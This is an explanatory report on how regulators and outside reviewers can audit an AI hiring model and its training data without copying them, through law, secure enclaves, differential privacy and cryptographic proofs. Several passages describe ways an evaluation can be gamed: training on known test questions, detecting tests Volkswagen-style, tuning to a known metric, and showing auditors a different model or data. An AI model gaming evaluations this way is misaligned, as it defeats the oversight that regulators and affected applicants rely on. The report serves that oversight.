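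Redaction also caused problems. The National Law Review (2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI first removed personal information and, according to the News Plaintiffs, removed so much that the magistrate judge called the sample "unusable". A reviewer who received CVs without dates, schools or employers would have the same problem.

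### When inspection turns into copying

A protocol that forbids copying doesn't always last. The New York protocol still lets the newspapers ask for a copy of the data by other means. In January 2025 the judge in the California authors' case ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, under a new security protocol. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains that OpenAI had offered only documents of 20,000 words or more and had warned that the full set would be less secure outside its own systems. The job site should expect that a court can override its ban on copying if inspection proves inadequate.

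Courts don't grant every request for training data. In a suit by artists, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the image company Midjourney withhold datasets that didn't come from LAION (*Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets*, June 2025). Google has resisted handing over datasets outside an agreed inspection process, which it says has already taken hundreds of hours of engineers' time (Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit*). Inspection is a lot of work for both sides, and a small developer may find it easier to hand over a sample.

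### Terms for ordinary users

A reviewer who has no separate agreement with the developer can test a public model as an ordinary user, but users accept terms of service that often ban scraping, reverse engineering and attempts to get around safeguards. Goldman reports in *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'* that in 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into vulnerabilities. A bias reviewer who sent the CV model thousands of invented applicants could break a ban on automated queries or false information.

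Writing in 2025, Henderson and Lemley doubted that courts would enforce many of these terms. At that time, developers had suspended some accounts, but no developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach. Some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying when copyright law allows it. Terms also bind only people who accept them, so they don't bind someone who merely finds a model's outputs posted online.

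Earlier internet cases suggest that researchers who break a website's terms may not violate hacking law but could still be liable for breach of contract. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington held that breaking the sites' terms would not in itself be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that the company hiQ had probably not broken the same act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. But later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

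The more immediate risk for researchers is losing their accounts. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform, and an AI developer can do the same without going to court. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

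The proposal behind that finding, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asks companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith (the legal safe harbour) or suspend them (the technical safe harbour). Researchers would have to protect users' privacy and avoid causing harm. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) wanted the federal government to take up the idea.

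HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, launched a voluntary version in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to exempt it from some of their terms of service. They also promise to support the researcher if someone else sues. But these commitments cover only systems the company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. An employer that adopted it therefore couldn't authorise a researcher to test the CV model on the developer's servers.

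The EU's 2009 Software Directive gives anyone entitled to use a copy of a program the right to observe, study and test how it works, and a contract can't take this right away. An employer that runs the CV model's software on its own computers could rely on this, though it is unclear whether weights count as a program. Someone who only queries a model over the internet has no copy, so the right probably doesn't help them.

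### When does review make a copy?

Even if every contract allows a review, copyright may still matter. Applicants generally own the copyright in the wording of their CVs, and the job site may have rights in the collection. In the United States, rights in a collection cover only an original selection or arrangement, but the EU also has a "database right" for anyone who invested substantially in gathering, checking or presenting the data.

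In practice, reading a CV on a screen doesn't infringe copyright. The EU exempts temporary copies that are a necessary part of a lawful use, and in 2014 the Court of Justice applied this to the copies a computer makes while someone views a web page. American courts have considered how long the data stays in memory. One appeals court held in 1993 that loading software into memory makes a copy, while another decided in 2008 that data held for about a second was too brief to count. A bias analysis that loads a million CVs for a week probably makes copies under both EU and American law, so the reviewer needs permission or an exception.

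| Exception | Who can use it | Can a contract override it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, official proceedings | Courts, authorities and parties, where national law allows | Depends on national law |
| EU, text and data mining for research | Universities and similar bodies with lawful access | No |
| EU, other text and data mining | Anyone with lawful access | Yes |
| US, fair use | Anyone, judged case by case | Courts disagree |

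Text and data mining means using software to analyse digital material for information such as patterns and trends. Counting CVs by age and sex fits that description. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a university researcher with lawful access can do this for scientific research whatever the contract says. A commercial auditor can do it only if the rightsholder has not reserved the right, and the job site can reserve it in the licence. But if the developer lets a university team in when its licence forbids this, the job site could argue that the team never had the lawful access the research exception requires.

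The exception for official proceedings is more promising for a regulator's auditor, but each EU country decides whether to adopt it. German law, for instance, allows individual copies for use in proceedings before a court or public authority. An auditor making a routine check before any proceedings have begun might not qualify.

The job site's database right may also be too weak to block an audit. In *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), a job-advertisement site objected to a search engine that indexed its listings. The Court of Justice held that the site could stop the indexing only if it threatened the site's ability to recover its investment. An auditor who only counts CVs may pose no such threat, because the audit takes no customers from the job site. But an owner with no database right can have more freedom to impose contract terms. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the court held that the limits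 EU database law places on contracts don't apply to a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects.

In the United States, fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copies, and the effect on the market. Most of these favor a bias audit. Auditors measure the CVs rather than read them for their writing, the CVs are mostly factual, and nobody buys an audit report in place of a CV collection. An audit might copy everything, but in 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to copy whole books to make them searchable. The congressional committee report on the fair use provision also gave reproduction in judicial proceedings as an example of fair use.

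Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court in the OpenAI case had not yet ruled in early November on whether training is fair use. An audit should be easier to defend than training, because its product doesn't compete with the works it copies. If an auditor copies a work for a US federal agency with the agency's authorisation, the copyright owner can claim compensation from the government but can't get an injunction.

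A separate American rule, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In 2024, researchers asked for one to cover testing AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* explains that Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter recommended against it because the researchers' difficulties came from platforms' control over their own services, not from section 1201.

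In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes that reasoning because it suggests that common research techniques don't break the rule in the first place. But a developer can still close a researcher's account. The U.S. Copyright Office is working on the next set of exemptions, which would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

Universities did better in 2024, when the office expanded an exemption for text and data mining. Outside researchers can now work on an existing collection through a secure connection without receiving it (Authors Alliance, *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024), which is close to what an auditor of the CVs needs. However, the exemption covers films and electronic books, not commercial training sets.

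### Clauses for the CV dataset

The job site and the developer could settle most of these questions in advance. The following clauses would let a regulator's auditor examine the CVs while the ban on copying stands:

1. The ban on copying stays in force. Temporary copies that a computer makes while someone analyses the CVs on the developer's machines do not break it, if the computer deletes them when the work ends.
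2. The developer may let a regulator, or an auditor whom the regulator appoints in writing, examine the CVs on those machines to check whether the model or its training data breaks the law. This applies whether the regulator orders the examination or only asks for it.
3. The developer must tell the job site before the examination starts, unless the law forbids it. The job site may ask the regulator for more safeguards but may not stop or delay the work.
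4. The auditor may train test models on the developer's machines and take away counts, rates, test results and the code that produced them. The auditor may not take away CVs or trained models, try to identify applicants, or use the material for any other purpose.
5. The developer must tell the auditor about any tools and analyses it already has that bear on the question, and must make up time lost to faults in its equipment.
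6. The auditor may report any finding to the regulator, with whatever extracts the regulator needs as evidence. Before anyone publishes the report, the developer and the job site have ten working days to point out personal data or trade secrets. They may not object to a finding because it is unfavourable.
7. The developer must keep the CVs and the auditor's saved work until the regulator confirms that the review and any appeal are over, even if the licence ends first. After the licence ends, it may use the CVs for nothing else.

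The second clause avoids the argument about what the law "requires". The fifth addresses the problem in New York, where the newspapers spent weeks on searches that they now say OpenAI could have run itself. The seventh prevents evidence from being deleted on a scheduled date, but it also keeps applicants' details on file for longer, so the regulator should set an end date.

The licence binds only the job site and the developer, so the auditor has to sign a short agreement containing the first, fourth and sixth clauses. The job site gives up little by accepting these terms, because no competitor gets the CVs and the developer can't use the auditor's visit as an excuse to share them more widely.

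Even with these clauses, the developer and the auditor need a lawful basis under the GDPR to look at applicants' data. If the developer collected ethnicity labels under Article 4a of the AI Act, that article's ban on access by "other parties" would still apply to those labels.

The clauses also can't limit a regulator's legal powers. If the auditor found strong signs of discrimination and a market surveillance authority decided to use its power to copy the data, the job site could ask the authority to keep the copy secure, but couldn't use the licence as a reason to refuse.

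## How can a reviewer run tests without receiving a copy?

A reviewer who isn't allowed to take a copy can work with the CVs or the model in four main ways, which differ in how much the developer and the reviewer have to trust each other. The table starts with the method that needs the most trust.

| Method | What the reviewer learns | What the developer reveals | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
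| Supervised room | Anything they find in the material | The material itself, to a few people | The developer trusts the reviewer to keep secrets; the reviewer trusts the developer to show the real material |
| Remote queries | Results the developer has approved | Those results | The reviewer trusts the developer to run the test honestly |
| Protected hardware | The result, with evidence of which software produced it | The result | Both trust the chip maker and usually a cloud company |
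| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated calculation is correct | The result and a fingerprint of the hidden data or model | Both trust the mathematics and the software |

### A supervised room

Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers give auditors full white-box access in a secure research environment on the developers' premises. They think this would be more flexible than access through an API and would make it harder to leak or reconstruct the model. Court protocols for inspecting training data work in much the same way.

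The main advantage is that a reviewer can investigate a surprising result immediately, for example by reading the fifty CVs with the strangest scores. But the reviewer will remember some of what they read. Casper and colleagues doubt that companies could enforce protective measures on outsiders as firmly as on employees without legal support. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the company can't share directly. A reviewer who gets a summary has to trust whoever set up the AI system.

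The size of the data is hardly a limit, since the newspapers' experts searched several hundred terabytes of OpenAI's text this way. The main demand is on people's time. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say that such arrangements are hard to repeat on a large scale because each tends to need a long legal agreement or a secure building.

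### Remote queries

The reviewer can instead work remotely and send the developer a program to run. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes free software for this called PySyft. The developer first supplies mock data, which has the same format as the real data but invented contents. The reviewer writes and tests a program on the mock data, then submits it with an explanation. If the developer approves, the program runs on the real data and the reviewer receives only the result.

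Beers and Toner describe a 2023 trial with the French video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers wanted to know whether its recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote code to compare each video's suggestiveness score with how strongly the algorithm recommended it, and Dailymotion ran the code on its own records. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the records, the two sides avoided an extensive legal review.

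A reviewer of the CV model could count interviews by age and sex in the same way. The program runs on the developer's computers, so the method should work for any dataset the developer can handle, and the main work is checking the code. OpenMined ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn. NIST, the US standards institute, is also working with OpenMined and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

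The weakness of this approach is that the developer controls the test. In the projects that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could refuse any question, so Beers and Toner want legislation to require companies to accept important research. The AI Act already lets market surveillance authorities demand remote access to the data behind high-risk systems. Reviewers with a right to ask would still need proof that the developer ran the program on the real data, because a company can doctor a query's result much as it can doctor a model's answers.

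### How repeated queries leak records

Harmless-looking totals can also expose individuals. Suppose a reviewer asks how many women over fifty in the CV data got an interview, and the answer is 312. The reviewer then asks the same question about women over fifty who have never worked as a harbour pilot, and the answer is 311. If the data contains only one woman over fifty who has been a harbour pilot, the reviewer knows that she got an interview. A rule against releasing small numbers wouldn't prevent this, because both answers are large.

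Differential privacy limits the leak by adding random noise to each answer. The noise has to be large enough that one person's record hardly affects what the reviewer sees. Formally, if *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, then for any set of possible answers

P(answer from *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from *D*′).

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most about 2.7. For a simple count, adding random noise from a Laplace distribution achieves this. The noise changes the count by no more than about 3 in 95% of cases.

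The added noise hardly matters for a large group. If 84 of 400 women got interviews, the noisy count will probably be between 81 and 87. With the men's rate at 30%, the impact ratio will be between about 0.68 and 0.73, compared with a true ratio of 0.70. For a group of 20 applicants with 4 interviews, the noisy count will be anywhere from 1 to 7, and the ratio between 0.17 and 1.17. A reviewer would learn almost nothing about small groups, whose members are the most likely to be missing from the training data.

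Each further question makes this worse because the privacy losses add up. A reviewer with a total allowance of ε = 1 who wants ten counts can use only 0.1 on each, which makes the noise ten times larger. The 84 interviews could then appear as anything from 54 to 114.

These settings are realistic. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot that added Laplace noise with ε = 1 to each figure and hid any result below 5. The cutoff would have removed the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men from New York City's sample bias-audit table. Noise is most useful for figures a reviewer will publish. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could reasonably ask for exact counts and add noise only to its public report.

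### Hiding the test from the developer

The developer can usually see what the reviewer is testing, whether the reviewer works in a supervised room or sends remote queries. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this undermines the result, and that reviewers need privacy as much as developers do. They found that most proposals for secure audits at the time protected only the developer, and that several assumed the developer would read the reviewer's code.

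A developer that sees the test questions may train its next model on them, even by accident. Bucknall and colleagues also worry about deliberate cheating, and compare it with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and let emissions rise at other times. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

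A company can sometimes game a test just by knowing what it measures. If the company behind the mole program learned that a reviewer would check only the share of melanomas the program catches, it could set the program to refer almost everybody. The program would then score very well while sending thousands of healthy people to hospital.

There are also arguments against keeping a reviewer's methods secret. Outsiders can't judge secret methods, and a developer often knows best how to find its own model's faults. After an early evaluation by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could vet reviewers, and that developers can help by giving them more access and information.

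Complete secrecy wouldn't suit a bias review. A law such as New York City's has to state its formula publicly, and a developer facing a penalty needs to see enough of the evidence to contest it. But the reviewer can keep the test applicants secret until then, and replace any that the developer has seen.

### Protected hardware

A secure enclave can let a reviewer test a model without seeing it, and without the developer seeing the test. The enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the chip, so even the company that operates the computer can't read what is inside. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Before uploading anything, the reviewer and the developer each compare this fingerprint with that of software they have inspected, a step called attestation.

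The two sides then encrypt their material and send it to the enclave. The enclave runs only code that both have approved, releases the result to the recipients they agreed on, and shuts down. If one side's code is secret, software can hide parts of it while checking that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, and a few public biology questions, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used a larger public model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in compressed form. Its enclave ran on ordinary processors, which made it expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip.

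The design also addresses the risk that a company shows auditors one model and sells another. The enclave links the audit result to a fingerprint of the model and records both in a public log. If the developer later also runs the model in an enclave for customers, an employer can check that the CV model it is using is the one that passed.

In August 2026, Google announced the first test with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two outside organizations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts on subjects such as hate speech, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to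 OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the reviewers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, citing figures from the chip maker Nvidia. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger delays on the same type of chip: about 21% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 27–30% for one with 30 billion. A reviewer could tolerate either overhead. Trask and colleagues say the real bottleneck is the legal agreements and the code review.

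The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. The company couldn't rewrite all of its software using open components in time, so AVERI agreed to let it run some software that AVERI couldn't inspect. Google also owned the cloud in which the enclave ran, and its services signed and checked the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that runs the computer, and here that company was also the one under review. Using a different cloud provider would make the next test more convincing.

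Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found that most of Nvidia's protection for graphics chips is closed and largely undocumented, and Schnabl and colleagues list several attacks that researchers have found on enclaves. Model size is another limit for now. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues leave that case for future work.

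None of these trials examined training data, but the steps would be the same. The CV developer would load the licensed CVs and its learning code into the enclave, and the reviewer would load a program that trains alternative models. The enclave would release only each alternative model's accuracy and impact ratio. This might comply with the AI Act's ban on "other parties" having access to sensitive data collected for bias checks, because the reviewer would never see a record. But the enclave doesn't check whether an approved result reveals too much, so the reviewer may still need to limit the number of queries or add noise.

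### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that wants to show an auditor that its claims model is accurate without disclosing the model. The developer of the CV model could similarly prove that a particular hidden model accepts 84 of 400 test applications from women.

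To prove that it ran the model correctly, the developer turns the calculation into an enormous set of equations between whole numbers, covering every multiplication and rounding step. It then publishes a fingerprint of the numbers that solve the equations, which commits it to those numbers. Random challenges combine the equations into a much smaller number of checks, which would almost certainly fail if any step were false. Extra random numbers mask the developer's answers, so the reviewer can verify them without learning the weights.

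This used to be practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The largest example now is FlashProve, which Anthropic released this year. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes how it proves the output of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, while hiding the weights. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a 1,024-token passage. That could be enough to check a yes-or-no verdict on a short CV.

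Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies. On one graphics chip, Sable proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. At that rate, a reviewer could check 800 CVs of that length for about $51 in a little under 21 hours. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge yet, which means each proof reveals a little about the weights. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the model completely, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

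Both systems prove results about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds slightly differently on different machines. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. If the developer sells the original but proves results about the whole-number version, a small gap between the results for men and women could differ between the two.

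Other methods need less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer fixes all the intermediate numbers in advance and then reveals a few that the reviewer picks at random. Fixing them took 5.8 milliseconds for the model that had needed 388 seconds. The guarantee is weaker, and the reviewer sees some of the weights, but a company that expects repeated checks would risk getting caught if it cheated. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids running the model. It uses the model's hidden weights and some summary information about the people it will judge to prove a limit on how unfair the model can be.

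Each of these proofs covers only a stated calculation on stated inputs. As Luck and colleagues point out, a model that passes on test data the developer already knew may fail on fresh data. Reviewers who use zero-knowledge proofs therefore still need secret or newly collected tests.

### Is the data shown the data used?

A developer that fears a bad result could show the reviewer a cleaned-up dataset. All four methods would then give a correct answer about the wrong data. To prevent this, the developer can make a cryptographic commitment before anyone asks for a review. A commitment is a short fingerprint calculated from the whole dataset and some random numbers. It must be "hiding", so that nobody can work out the data from the fingerprint, and "binding", so that the developer can't later find different data with the same fingerprint.

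The developer would send the fingerprint to a regulator when training starts. If someone later recalculates it from the full dataset, even one altered comma will change the result. For a large collection, the developer can more conveniently fingerprint each record, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one is left. The developer can then prove that any one of a million CVs belongs to the committed set by providing that CV and about twenty fingerprints, without revealing the other CVs.

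This allows a reviewer to check a sample. Suppose the developer altered 1% of the CVs after committing to them. Each CV that the reviewer picks at random has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one altered CV is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An altered CV won't match its committed fingerprint, and a CV that the developer can't produce also counts as a failure. The chance of catching alterations is almost the same for a million CVs as for a billion. The reviewer has to choose the sample after the developer has committed, or the developer could leave those 300 CVs intact and alter others. Rarer alterations are harder to catch. If the developer altered only 0.1% of the CVs, 300 checks would find an altered one just 26% of the time, and the reviewer would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance.

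Passing this check shows that the data has not changed since the commitment, but not that the developer trained the model on it. A developer could commit to a balanced set of CVs and train on a different set. It could also train on the committed CVs plus a million others, or leave out most of the women's CVs.

### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training is meant to close this gap. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines one for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds many decision trees and could well be used in a simple CV-scoring tool. The developer proves that it has a dataset matching one commitment, and that running the stated training procedure on that dataset produces the model matching a second commitment. The reviewer sees neither the data nor the model. If the proof covers all of training, a developer that secretly added or left out records would get a different model, and the proof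 would fail.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that would suit a bias review. The developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights, then answers an auditor's questions about either one and proves that each answer is correct. The auditor could ask how many of the CVs came from women over fifty and know that the count came from the data used to train the model.

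Proving that a model was trained as claimed is much harder than proving that it produced a single answer, because training takes far longer, uses random choices and repeats an enormous number of steps that each depend on the last. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) called such proofs feasible only for limited models. In one of its examples, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a calculation that takes 1.5 seconds to run took 16.7 seconds to prove.

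*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. But each proof covers a challenge of only 512 tokens and reflects the training data only through the finished weights. This is far less than checking every step of training, and a reviewer couldn't rely on it to show that no other CVs were used.

A simpler approach is to repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights. Different graphics chips round numbers differently, so the results normally differ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* solved this by controlling the rounding, and reproduced a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 exactly on three kinds of chip. Whoever repeats the training needs the data, so this would have to happen in a supervised room or an enclave. Repeating the training also takes at least as much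 computation as the original run.

These methods have other gaps. A proof of training doesn't hide the training procedure, which Cen and colleagues considered more revealing than the data or the model. If the developer started from another company's model, a proof of the last stage doesn't show what that company used to train it. The developer could also train the model honestly a hundred times with different random choices and keep the version it likes best.

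The proof also doesn't show that the data is genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that someone has already authenticated the dataset, which it says is usual in work on proofs of training. A developer could fabricate CVs for thousands of successful older women, commit to those CVs and prove that it trained on them.

In the CV case, the job site could calculate its own fingerprint of the CVs when it delivers them and send that fingerprint to the regulator. A reviewer could then confirm that the committed CVs came from the site. If the developer corrected or removed any CVs before training, the fingerprints would no longer match, and the developer would have to prove that step as well.
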